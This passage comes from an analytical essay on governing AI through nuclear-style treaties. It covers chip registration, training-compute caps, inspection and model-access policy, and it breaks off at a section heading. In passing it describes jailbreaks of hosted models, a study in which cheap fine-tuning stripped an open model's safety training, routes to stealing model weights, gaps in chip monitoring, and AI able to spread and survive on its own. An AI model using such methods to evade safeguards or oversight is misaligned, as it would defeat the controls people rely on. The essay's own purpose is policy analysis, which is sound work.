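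Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. All countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks within three months, and the veto would remain. Each side asked the other to take the main risk first. Gromyko later said the Security Council could still impose sanctions, but that Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control* (1946).

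The Soviet position then moved a little. *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, written by the historian David Holloway for the Wilson Center, uses Stalin's papers to show that in November 1946 he approved a call for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system. This may have been mainly for show. In August 1945 Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb, and Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin would certainly not have given it up.

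On 31 December 1946, ten of the twelve members of the UN Atomic Energy Commission voted for Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet Union could expect to lose most votes without a veto, which the count suggests is why it valued having one. According to an official history from OSTI, the US Department of Energy's information office, the plan was dead by early 1947. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, less than three and a half years after the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

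Better diplomacy would probably not have saved the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe argue that any inspection thorough enough to reassure the United States would have looked to the Soviet Union like a threat to its existence. Many American officials also wanted to keep the bomb, because the shrinking US army could not defend Europe without it. Historians know much less about Soviet decisions than American ones, so this judgement is less certain for the Soviet side.

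### The Non-Proliferation Treaty as a bargain

Governments next tried something much weaker. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes and inspects civilian nuclear technology, but states and companies own the mines, reactors and enrichment plants. *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), a blog essay by Signore Galilei, concludes that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than one powerful monopoly. The best test of that idea is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970 and relies on the IAEA's inspectors.

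The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five weapon states, which had all exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. They promise not to pass weapons on or help others to make them. The other members promise not to acquire any and accept inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return, Article IV affirms their right to peaceful nuclear energy, and Article VI commits all members to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Any member can leave with three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

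The promise by states without nuclear weapons not to build them is easier to check than the weapon states' promise to pursue disarmament. IAEA inspectors compare the nuclear material a state declares with what they measure, and use seals and cameras between visits. They try to detect the loss of enough material for one bomb, which they put at 8 kilograms of plutonium. Article VI, which contains the disarmament promise, has no deadline, no limit on warheads and no inspectors, so a weapon state can keep its arsenal for decades without clearly breaking the rule.

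Article IV also brought back the problem that the Acheson-Lilienthal consultants had tried to remove. A member may legally enrich uranium under inspection, so an enrichment plant alone is not a warning sign, and a state can get close to a bomb without breaking the treaty. Inspectors could also miss secret sites. Before the 1991 Gulf War, they mainly visited places that governments had declared, and Iraq ran a large weapons programme elsewhere. In 1997 the IAEA introduced an additional agreement that gives inspectors wider access, but each state decides whether to sign it.

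Even so, far fewer countries acquired the bomb than many had feared. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. By 2025 nine had them: the five recognised by the treaty, North Korea, and three states that never joined it (India, Pakistan and Israel, which has not confirmed its arsenal). South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory. If each holder carried the invented 0.1% yearly risk used in the earlier calculation, nine independent holders would have a 16% chance of causing a catastrophe over 20 years, compared with 39% for 25.

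It is uncertain how much the treaty did to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Kennedy may have been too pessimistic, and American protection gave allies such as West Germany and Japan less reason to build bombs. But the consultants of 1946 saw no prospect of security in a ban backed only by inspection, and an arrangement much like that has held for most countries for over fifty years.

North Korea is the clearest failure. It joined the treaty in 1985, and in 1992 inspectors found that its account of its plutonium did not match their measurements. When the IAEA demanded access to two more sites, North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty, then suspended its withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect. In January 2003 it revived the withdrawal and claimed that it needed to give only one more day's notice. It tested a bomb in 2006. The inspectors had detected the problem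 but had no power to stop it. The IAEA can only refer a violation to the Security Council, where the five recognised weapon states hold the veto that Baruch wanted to remove.

The treaty did much less to limit concentration. The world's stock of warheads kept growing until the mid-1980s, when it reached about 70,000. It had fallen to about 12,000 by 2025, mainly because the Cold War ended and Washington and Moscow agreed on cuts between themselves. Members without weapons initially had some leverage because the treaty ran for 25 years and they could have refused to renew it, but in 1995 they agreed to extend it indefinitely. In 2017, 122 states voted for a new treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined. The five recognised nuclear states could deter one another, which protected other countries only indirectly.

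### How far the comparison with AI holds

Many researchers use this history as a guide to governing AI. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes the treaty and the IAEA among its models for limiting AI training. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw such lessons, as well as the main objections to them.

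One objection to the comparison with AI is that nuclear control depends on physical material. Barnard and colleagues wrote that their problem would have been vastly harder if atomic energy could come from clay or iron instead of uranium. Model weights are closer to clay, because copying them costs almost nothing and a thief can take a copy without leaving anything missing, whereas stolen plutonium would leave a gap in the owner's stock. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that assessments of its abilities are often wrong.

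Defenders of the comparison reply that chips are physical too. Hatz cites Baker's argument that governments could make AI verification about as manageable as nuclear verification by concentrating on hardware. But Sastry and colleagues, who also favour controlling chips, concede that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material and that the release of model weights has no direct nuclear parallel. Gains in efficiency widen the difference, because the compute needed for a given AI ability falls at least 3-fold a year, while physics keeps the minimum amount of plutonium for a bomb fairly stable. At a 3-fold annual fall, the IAEA's 8-kilogram figure for plutonium would shrink to about 33 grams in five years.

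Critics also point out that states ran the early nuclear programmes, while companies lead in AI. This matters less for preventing spread than it might seem, because governments can regulate the companies on their territory. The 1946 plan allowed private laboratories and power plants, with the Authority dealing with each government and each government dealing with its own firms. Five companies also own most of the world's AI compute, so inspectors would deal with relatively few owners. Concentration is the harder problem, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty relies on governments to control what happens on their soil and has no provision for a company that becomes more powerful than its government.

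AI's general usefulness is a stronger objection. A country that renounced nuclear weapons could still generate nuclear power, and the technology's economic value was unclear in the 1940s anyway. AI is already used across the economy, and the same weights can often perform both harmless and dangerous tasks, so a state that gave up the most capable models might also give up much of their economic value. Zaidi and Dafoe also point out that once a state can be sure of striking back after a nuclear attack, further weapons add little, while AI's strategic value has no obvious ceiling. This matters for the risk of domination, because nuclear powers with unequal arsenals could still deter one another, but a state slightly behind in AI might fear that it would fall further behind and never catch up.

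The last major difference is shared belief in the danger. The bombing of Hiroshima showed the world what nuclear weapons do, and critics say there is no comparable agreement about the risks of AI. But widespread fear was not enough for an agreement in 1946. Zaidi and Dafoe find that Stalin did not seem to fear the bomb or an arms race, and that many American officials expected to stay ahead for years. Boudreaux and colleagues, whom Hatz cites, argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable and both wanted to stop others from getting the bomb. If they are right, what the leading states stand to lose matters more than general alarm, and rivals may agree to stop the spread of a weapon only after they have both built it.

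Hatz defends the comparison partly because it can be useful even where the technologies differ. It offers concepts for thinking about rivalry, makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, and helps people avoid plans that have already failed. The lessons from failed plans seem the most valuable. For instance, the Baruch Plan's failure suggests that rivals will reject an AI agreement that locks in one country's lead. But we cannot tell from the review how often the comparison helps, because it included only works that use nuclear history to give advice about AI, which probably excluded writers who saw nothing worth borrowing. Many of the works also rely on the same few events, and Zaidi and Dafoe caution that the early nuclear period is to some extent a single observation, which one large shock could have changed.

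## Limits on chips and training, and how they would be checked

Several proposals would keep count of AI chips, as nuclear inspectors do with a scarce material, since frontier training needs thousands of chips and only a few companies can make them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is the most detailed. It contains a draft treaty of fifteen articles, with a commentary on each. The treaty is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence until researchers know how to make it safe, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades. They accept that governments are not ready to sign such a treaty, and they describe its numbers as best guesses.

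### A council of two

An Executive Council would govern the agreement. At first its only members would be the United States and China, though it could admit others. It could act only when all its members agreed. A Coalition Technical Body, under a Director-General appointed by the council, would track chips, coordinate inspections and classify research. Either council member could veto the technical body's decisions. In an emergency the Director-General could change a training limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

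Other countries would accept the same limits with much less say over them. They could recommend amendments, but only the council could adopt them, and they could attend council debates only by invitation. The Technical Body would pass everything it learned to Washington and Beijing. Scher and colleagues argue, probably correctly, that no agreement is viable without these two governments and that a small council can change the rules quickly. But members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty could vote on whether to renew it after 25 years, whereas this agreement has no end date. The two governments could check each other, but other countries could do little when the two agreed.

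### Counting chips and registering sites

Each country would first have 120 days to locate every cluster of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and move it into a declared facility. It would also give the Technical Body a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities and serial numbers, and update it every 90 days. Anyone moving chips would need to give 14 days' notice and get approval. Broken chips would count as working ones until the Technical Body certified their destruction. Private owners would keep their chips, but the owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a larger data centre and use it remotely. Large data centres could stay where they are.

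Scher and colleagues expect smaller data centres to be harder to find. Those with 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide because of their size and power use, and intelligence agencies can probably find sites a tenth as large. It is unclear whether they could find sites with 1,000 chips, and sites with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. For small sites, each government would have to search its own territory, using sales records, compulsory reporting and interviews with technicians who build data centres. Inspectors would oversee the process, but a government that wanted to hide chips would still be running the search for them. Smuggled chips may also leave no formal records to search.

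New chips are easier to follow because so few factories make them. The Technical Body would monitor them from the factory to the data centre, and any factory it could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Members could normally sell chips to one another but not to non-members. Sales of chipmaking machines, even between members, would need the consent of the whole council, because a country could otherwise join, build up its own chip industry and leave. The council could also cap the world's yearly output of AI chips.

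### Limits on training runs

The draft treaty sets its limits in operations (FLOP) because developers can calculate in advance how many a training run will use. Limiting what AI systems can do would be ideal, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, and after training it may be too late.

| Size of training run | Rule for members |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or oversight |
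| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Approved methods only, with written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Further training of a model older than the agreement, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

The middle band gives the two governments a great deal of power. A university in Brazil that wanted to train a model of this size would have to show its code and data to the Technical Body, and either the American or the Chinese inspector could refuse permission. The Technical Body could also demand a copy of the finished model.

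The ban would begin at less training compute than some existing models used. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure to leave room for better algorithms. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 in proposals for international agreements. The EU's AI Act uses a higher threshold than MIRI's, 10^25, and a former American executive order used 10^26. Passing those legal thresholds brings extra duties such as reporting, whereas passing MIRI's upper threshold would be illegal.

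Proposed thresholds differ widely, which shows how little anyone knows about the right one. Models trained with more computation tend to be more capable, but this is only an observed trend, and the link between capability and danger is looser still. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that regulators keep a threshold up to date by running a broad set of tests on new models and lowering the threshold whenever one matches an earlier model's performance with less computation. This would correct for better algorithms, but regulators would still need another way to choose the initial threshold.

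### How long a small cluster would take

The registration line and the training cap are meant to work together. Someone with an unregistered cluster should need so long to reach the cap that it isn't worth trying. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second, and a well-run training job might use half of that. For a cluster of 16 H100s, right at the registration line, the time to reach 10^24 operations is

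10^24 ÷ (16 × 10^15 × 0.5) = 1.25 × 10^8 seconds, or about four years.

The same cluster would reach the lower threshold of 10^22 in about two weeks. Scher and colleagues estimate one week for the lower threshold and two years for the upper one, because they assume less precise arithmetic, which the chip does twice as fast. On either estimate, the owner of a small cluster could secretly complete a training run that requires approval, but would need years to complete one that the treaty bans outright.

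Colossus 2 has over a million H100-equivalents, which would reach the cap in about half an hour if they could all work on one run at the same rate. Inspectors would therefore have to know what a big data centre is doing as well as where it is. The count of chips must also be nearly complete. If the search missed 1% of the 17.1 million H100-equivalents in Stanford HAI's world total, a group that brought those together could reach the cap in just over three hours. Scher and colleagues likewise argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not on their share of the total.

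The four-year figure also assumes that algorithms don't improve. If the computation needed for a given ability kept falling 3-fold a year, the low end of Barnett's range, then after four years 16 chips could train a model as capable as today's 10^24-FLOP model in about 18 days. If it fell 60-fold a year, the high end, they could do so in 24 days after only one year of progress.

### Restricting research

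For this reason the draft restricts research as well as hardware. The restrictions cover better ways to train general-purpose AI, methods for training across scattered sites, and more advanced AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, could continue. The Technical Body would class each restricted topic as either controlled, so research could continue under monitoring, or prohibited. Members could not fund, host, teach or publish prohibited research, and each would set up an agency to penalise people who carried it out.

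Scher and colleagues say they dislike this part but consider it necessary. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind current language models, alone cut the computation needed for training about 7-fold. Another advance of that size could come with little warning. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track who employs them, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. This is more practical than it sounds because the leading AI companies have roughly 5,000 technical staff, and the people essential to frontier models probably number in the hundreds.

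Restrictions on research are still the hardest part of the agreement to check. Data centres can be detected from their power use and satellite images, but a few people working on a new approach may need only ordinary computers, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, so a large number of people might find something useful. Interviews would also miss research done by AI systems. Barnett, one of the draft's authors, warns that restrictions aimed at human researchers would be far less effective once AI could do the work. The restrictions also have a political drawback, because two governments would decide which ideas in a large field of science other people could publish.

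### How inspectors would check

Scholefield and colleagues rank the ways of checking an agreement from most to least feasible: customs and financial records, remote sensing, inspections, and mechanisms built into the hardware. The order roughly matches how much governments have already used each one. The methods that reveal most about what a chip is doing are also the least developed.

Customs data, sales records, satellite images and infrared cameras can help to locate chips now, though they work best on large shipments and large sites. A more precise method would use the chip itself to verify its location. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how a trusted computer would send the chip a cryptographic challenge and time its response. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. The signal must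 travel both ways, so a chip that responds within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of that computer. This is harder to fake than a location reported by the chip's owner, but it gives only a maximum distance. It also needs suitable chips, and Barnett recommends it for the next generation.

Other on-chip mechanisms would limit what the hardware can do. A chip might need a regularly renewed digital licence to keep working, or it might refuse to connect to enough other chips for a large training run. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Aarne, Fist and Withers that ideal versions would take two to five years to develop, while less secure ones could be developed in months. The estimate assumed that the mechanisms would face competent governments that might try to defeat them but would suffer if caught. More than a year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress.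 In August 2026 Barnett wrote that such mechanisms still had to move beyond prototypes and demonstrations. Existing chips would need new parts or extra monitoring. A remote off switch would give its holder power over every chip owner, and the draft would allow the council to have one.

Governments have much more experience with site inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals, and American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's missile sites despite deep distrust. Under the draft, inspectors would monitor declared data centres continuously. If someone had credible information about a secret site, the council could order a "challenge inspection", and the host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. Each country would face at most 20 of these a year.

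But the council can order an inspection only by consensus, so the United States or China could block one on its own territory. The Soviet Union wanted to keep a similar veto in 1946. Scher and colleagues rely partly on national intelligence agencies to detect what inspections miss, and partly on whistleblowers, to whom members would offer asylum. Military data centres would still be hard to inspect. The draft allows less intrusive checks at sensitive sites because governments may refuse anything more, though secret work might be most likely there.

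Once inspectors are inside, their main task is to tell whether the chips are training a model or running a finished one, which is called *inference*. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so slow cables can prevent large training runs while still allowing inference. Inspectors could also measure power use and heat, or ask the operator to declare each job and then rerun some of the jobs to check that the results match. Belfield describes a lighter check, in which an auditor sends a small puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with an undeclared job, and the auditor learns nothing about the job.

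These workload checks are at an early stage, and new training methods could make some of them unreliable. If the Technical Body could not be confident about a site, the draft would require its operator to switch the chips off while inspectors watched. This is the most dependable check available today, but the owner loses all use of the hardware, so how much members give up under the treaty will depend largely on how good the monitoring is.

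### Responding to a breach

A member that suspected another of cheating would first ask for an explanation. The accused country would have 36 hours to acknowledge the request and five days to answer it. If the answer was unsatisfactory, the council could investigate, impose extra monitoring, make the country give up hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions.

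The agreement would let any member take measures including cyberattacks on AI projects, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. The member would need credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence in breach of the agreement, and it could act even in a country that had never joined. Such measures would be a last resort, normally after sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council. The attacker would have to publish its reasons and the conditions for stopping, and it could not use the action to take territory or change a government. Other members would promise not to retaliate. The council would review each action afterwards, but since it decides by consensus, the United States or China could block a finding against itself. Few countries besides these two could carry out such an attack on a major power.

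A country could leave the agreement with 12 months' notice, compared with three months under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. During that year it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment. Scher and colleagues note that this requirement goes beyond the withdrawal terms they could find in earlier treaties. They designed it with cases like North Korea in mind, and it is less clear who would make the United States or China comply.

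### Who gains from the draft

The strongest argument that the draft protects against concentration of power is that it would stop anyone from gaining the largest possible lead. Scher and colleagues expect that, without an agreement, a private company would probably build superintelligence, and that perhaps one to ten people would control it. They concede that chip tracking and surveillance of researchers could help an authoritarian government, but consider this much less dangerous. The argument depends on how likely superintelligence is. Someone who thinks it is distant would see the draft as giving two governments new powers for little benefit.

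The draft would also preserve much of today's inequality. America would give up its lead in developing new models, as Scher and colleagues admit, but its companies would keep their chips and could still run far more copies of existing models than anyone else. China would gain equal authority over the rules, along with access to information about every declared site. Countries outside the council would be safer from a rival's sudden breakthrough but would have little chance of catching up.

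The draft would stop new and more dangerous models from spreading by preventing anyone from training them. It would do little about the open-weight models that people have already downloaded, apart from banning large amounts of further training.

### An agency and a chips agreement

Belfield proposes a less restrictive system in which frontier training would continue under supervision. An International AI Agency would set safety standards, monitor compliance and help countries share the benefits of AI, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear power. Belfield wants to supervise whoever is at the frontier, so the threshold would start at 10^26 FLOP and rise over time to cover only a few leading systems. Scher and colleagues at MIRI want to keep everyone below a fixed level of danger, so their threshold might have to fall over time.

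A Secure Chips Agreement would give the agency some enforcement power, because members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country it had not found compliant. Members would start with a chip registry, which Belfield thinks could work with reports from just six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. They would then add a chain of custody, backed by random audits, that made the last recorded holder of a missing chip responsible for it. Later chips would have location checks and other security features. The rules would not affect ordinary electronics, since only about one chip in 400,000 is an advanced AI chip.

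The threat to withhold chips is effective because chips age quickly, and a country that stockpiled them would fall behind within a few years without new ones. The countries that control the supply chain therefore hold most of the power. Belfield lists these as the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Big importers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia might resent being judged by them, and Belfield acknowledges that critics could call the arrangement as unfair as the nuclear treaty.

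The penalty hardly applies to the suppliers themselves, which is a bigger problem for the balance of power. Taiwan or the Netherlands could in theory check the United States, which depends on Taiwanese factories and Dutch machines, but Belfield attributes their cooperation with American chip policy partly to their alliances with Washington. Belfield also thinks the agency would more likely consist of American allies without China. Such an agency could slow the spread of frontier AI to other countries but could do little to stop its leading member from dominating them.

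The plan also assumes that frontier AI will keep needing vast amounts of hardware. Belfield accepts that the case for it would be much weaker if algorithms improved greatly or if developers could easily train models across scattered sites.

### A treaty that pauses training when tests find danger

MIRI and Belfield focus heavily on chips, while the conditional treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues relies more on testing models. National AI safety institutes, the government bodies that evaluate advanced models, would set a compute threshold and examine every model above it during development. If they found an unacceptable risk, member governments would have to pause the work. The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian AI, and would have to include the United States and China. Unlike some earlier proposals, it does not exempt an international laboratory from the limits.

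This would sacrifice much less than a general halt if the feared dangers never appeared. But it needs tests that can justify stopping a valuable project, and those do not yet exist. Britain's institute has said that evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Researchers also disagree about whether tests should have to show danger or safety. Luca Righetti wants tests that would convince policymakers that a model is dangerous, such as a trial of whether it helps non-experts make a biological weapon. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who have drafted a treaty of their own, think developers should have to show that a model is safe. With today's tests, Righetti's approach could let dangerous projects continue, while Miotti and Wasil's could stop nearly all projects.

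The institutes would gain the most power, and some would gain far more than others. The most sensitive tests need access to a model's inner workings, which a government may allow only its own institute to have. Other countries would then have to accept the American or Chinese institute's findings about its own country's companies. Scher and colleagues would add that a test during or after training may come too late, because a dangerous model might already exist by then.

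### Certifying whole countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes leaving the inspection of companies mostly to national regulators. A new International AI Organization would certify whole jurisdictions, checking whether each country's laws and regulators met an agreed minimum. International bodies for aviation, shipping and anti-money-laundering already work in a similar way. The proposal could make it easier for countries with leading laboratories to join, because fewer foreign officials would see the laboratories' secrets.

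Members would enforce the standards by banning imports of goods whose supply chains used AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. Later, a country might have to adopt these trade restrictions to keep its own certificate. A member that left enforcement to the others, as members of an agreement are usually tempted to do, could then lose its own access to markets. Members could avoid enforcing the rules only by acting together.

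Countries that supply chips and countries with large consumer markets would both gain power from this. The European Union, for example, makes few AI chips, but companies everywhere want to sell to it. Influence would therefore be spread more widely than under Belfield's plan. Trager and colleagues also want countries without frontier AI to have seats on the organisation's board. Much of this would depend on whether customs officials could tell which products had involved uncertified AI.

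The main gap in Trager and colleagues' plan is that it covers only civilian AI. They exclude AI built under direct state authority for sensitive purposes such as military and intelligence work, because they think negotiating over it would be slower and harder. The plan could reduce the spread of dangerous civilian systems and hold companies to common standards, but a government could still use its own military AI to dominate others without losing its certificate.

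### Export controls as one-sided limits

The United States has had export controls on advanced AI chips since October 2022 without any such agreement, and some allies later joined. Belfield treats these controls as the foundation for a chips agreement because they have already made governments track chips and investigate smuggling.

Unlike a treaty, the controls limit a rival's hardware but not how much the United States itself trains, so they work against proliferation while helping to preserve an American lead. China has no say in the rules and gets no inspections of American data centres in return, so it has strong reasons to smuggle chips, make its own and find ways to train with less computation. A treaty would create some of these incentives too, but it could compensate China with limits on American AI. Belfield argues that a chips agreement would at least let a restricted country regain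 access by meeting agreed standards.

Chip controls could help or hinder a later agreement. American officials can offer to relax them in exchange for inspections. But the controls also push China to build an independent supply chain. The more it succeeds, the less it would lose by refusing an agreement, and the more factories inspectors would have to watch.

### The closing window

All these agreements assume that governments will still be able to control AI when they decide to. Barnett's *The Closing Window* (August 2026) identifies fifteen ways they could lose that ability and judges how hard each would be to reverse. It uses the MIRI draft as the model for what governments would need to do to control AI.

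| How hard to reverse | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | More efficient algorithms; new kinds of AI that need less training; creation of a catastrophically dangerous model; release of such a model; release of AI that can spread and survive on its own |
| Difficult | Chips spread beyond tracking; more places make chips; training works across scattered sites; research limits fail; society comes to depend on AI; world politics changes |
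| Reversible | Owners defeat chip monitoring; AI companies gain political influence; countries refuse inspections; threats against violators lack force |

The central argument is that stopping the training of a dangerous model is far easier than controlling it afterwards, because a finished model needs few chips to run. Even if a country deleted the model, other countries could not be sure that every copy was gone. The weights of the largest open models take up only about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive, and normal training leaves many copies on different machines. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

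Nobody knows exactly when it will become too late to halt AI development, so Barnett recommends acting early. Governments could track existing chips, keep chip production in a few places, develop monitoring mechanisms, require companies to report what their systems can do, and begin sharing information between the United States and China. These steps would keep a halt possible without imposing one, and Barnett considers the burden fairly small.

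The paper makes a good case that delay is risky, but it doesn't show how much time is left. Its ratings of reversibility are judgements without dates or probabilities. The fifteen dangers also affect one another; for example, untracked chips matter more if algorithms improve. Some of the advice would increase concentration. Barnett suggests selling fewer chips directly to small buyers and having them rent computing power from large cloud companies, which would make chips easier to monitor. But this would also make more people dependent on the five companies that already own most of the world's AI compute, and a concentrated supply chain would preserve the power of the countries that control it. To guard against both monopoly control and uncontrolled spread, those recommendations need limits on how suppliers can use their position.

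The assumption that existing models are safe to run is the one most likely to be out of date. Scher and colleagues based their rules on models as of August 2025, which did not obviously seem capable of doing much to advance superintelligence. A year later, Barnett described companies racing to automate AI research. If a model that can do such research already exists, a cap on training is no longer enough, and governments would also have to control who runs the model. A registration threshold of 16 chips would then be too high, because someone could run the model on a smaller cluster that they would not have to register.

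## Who may use or hold a finished model

The danger from a finished model that can cause mass harm depends on who can use it and who holds its weights. In 2026, American AI companies and the US government had to settle both questions for models that could break into much of the world's software, and they had no agreement with other states to guide them.

### From secret use to a free download

A developer can keep a model for its own staff, share it with organisations it has vetted, sell access to the public, or publish the weights. Vetted organisations and subscribers send requests to computers that the developer or a cloud company controls, so they can use the model without holding the weights.

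| Who has access | Concentration | Proliferation | Can the developer take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own staff | Highest, since outsiders may not know what the model can do | Low unless someone steals the weights | Yes |
| Vetted organisations | High, since the developer chooses who benefits | Fairly low, though a vetted user could abuse or leak what it learns | Yes, for future use |
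| The paying public | Lower, but the developer still sets the terms | Depends on how well the safeguards work | Yes, for future use |
| Anyone, by download | Lowest for this model, though owners of big data centres can run more copies | Highest, since users can remove the safeguards | No |

Closing an account doesn't undo what its owner has already done with it. An intruder who used a hosted model to find a flaw in a hospital's software still knows about the flaw, and a rival who recorded the model's answers can still train on them.

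Secret internal use does the most to prevent misuse by outsiders, but it also puts the developer in the best position to dominate them. Regulators and rivals cannot respond to an ability they don't know about, and makers of software or vaccines cannot prepare for it.

Developers can also offer one model on different terms to different people. According to Wingrove and Metz's *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (2026), Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the public in June 2026 with safeguards that passed certain requests about cybersecurity and biology to a weaker model. Selected organisations were to get Mythos 5, the same model without some of those safeguards. OpenAI planned a broad release of its Astra model but initially kept the strongest hacking abilities for trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

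Users find "jailbreaks", ways of phrasing a request that get around a hosted model's safeguards. Anthropic suspects that no developer can prevent every jailbreak, so it tries to make them narrow or expensive and to catch the rest by monitoring. It kept Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days for this monitoring. The provider of a hosted model can therefore see what its customers are working on, and it can also change the service without telling them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* reports that Anthropic apologised in June for silently limiting Fable 5's answers to users it suspected of trying to copy the model.

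### Keeping the weights from thieves

Every form of access short of a download depends on nobody stealing the weights. In the RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Lahav and colleagues identified 38 ways to steal them, from bribing staff to breaking into the building. They defined five levels of security, ranging from one that can stop amateurs to one that can withstand a top-priority operation by the most capable states. They thought developers could not yet reach the highest level and would need help from national security agencies to do so.

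One useful defence against theft is to limit how fast data can leave the data centre. At one gigabyte a second, a thief could copy a very large model (about one terabyte) in 17 minutes, but at two megabytes a second it would take almost six days. Text uses so little bandwidth that the slower connection could still serve about 10,000 users at once. A service with millions of users needs a much faster connection, and its heavier traffic makes theft harder to detect.

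A state that stole a model would probably keep it secret, so the theft might add only one holder. A criminal group or an angry employee might publish it, which would have the same effect as an open release. Good security guards against both, but it also helps prolong the developer's monopoly. The Cosmos Institute essay *When Decentralization Fails* generally favours leaving AI governance to professional bodies and other local institutions, but it says that securing frontier weights needs some coordination by states or between them. That coordination will be awkward, because an inspector who learns how another country's laboratory protects its weights also learns how someone might steal them.

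### The argument over open weights

Developers can't take back open weights once they release them. This is why people who fear concentrated control of AI value open weights, and also why people who fear misuse oppose them. A hospital that runs a downloaded model on its own computers keeps its patients' data to itself, and no foreign company or government can switch the model off. Independent researchers can study the weights directly. Competition from free models also limits what the leading companies can charge.

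The case against releasing a model's weights openly is that users can easily remove its safeguards. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish showed this in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023). With one graphics processor and less than $200, they retrained Meta's open model until it refused only about 1% of harmful requests on two tests. The developer of a downloaded model also can't monitor its users or close their accounts.

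A developer might instead keep the model from learning the dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tried this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), removing text related to biological threats from the training data of fairly small models. The models then resisted 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of such text, though they could still use dangerous information that someone included in a request. This approach is promising for biology, where much of the danger lies in specialist knowledge, but it will probably work less well for hacking. Anthropic attributes the hacking ability of its Mythos models to general skill in programming and reasoning, which a developer could hardly filter out without ruining the product.

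The case for publishing a model's weights depends on the danger. If defenders can prepare within a year, a developer can wait a year before releasing the weights. If no defence is expected, it is safer to filter the training data or keep the weights closed. But keeping them closed only delays the danger, because open models have trailed the leading models by months.

### A head start for defenders

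*Differential access* means giving defenders a capability before attackers have it. A simple model shows what a head start can achieve. Suppose a program has 100 flaws. Defenders find each one with probability *d* and fix a share *f* of those they find. Attackers independently find each with probability *a*. The expected number of flaws that attackers can exploit is

100 × *a* × (1 − *f* × *d*).

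The table uses invented probabilities of 10% for weak tools and 90% for strong ones.

| Who has strong tools | Exploitable flaws if defenders fix everything they find | Exploitable flaws if they fix 12% |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 9 | 10 |
| Defenders only | 1 | 9 |
| Both sides | 9 | 80 |

If defenders fix everything they find, giving both sides strong tools leaves the world no worse off. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Garfinkel and Dafoe reached the related conclusion that greater effort on both sides may help attackers at first and defenders later. Under the same condition, when both sides have equally good tools, the number of exploitable flaws in this model peaks at 25, when each side finds half of all flaws.

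If few flaws are fixed, the situation gets much worse once attackers catch up. In Project Glasswing, the largest test of differential access so far, software maintainers had fixed roughly 12% of reported flaws by November 2026. Many of those reports were recent, so the final share should be higher.

### Who got into Project Glasswing
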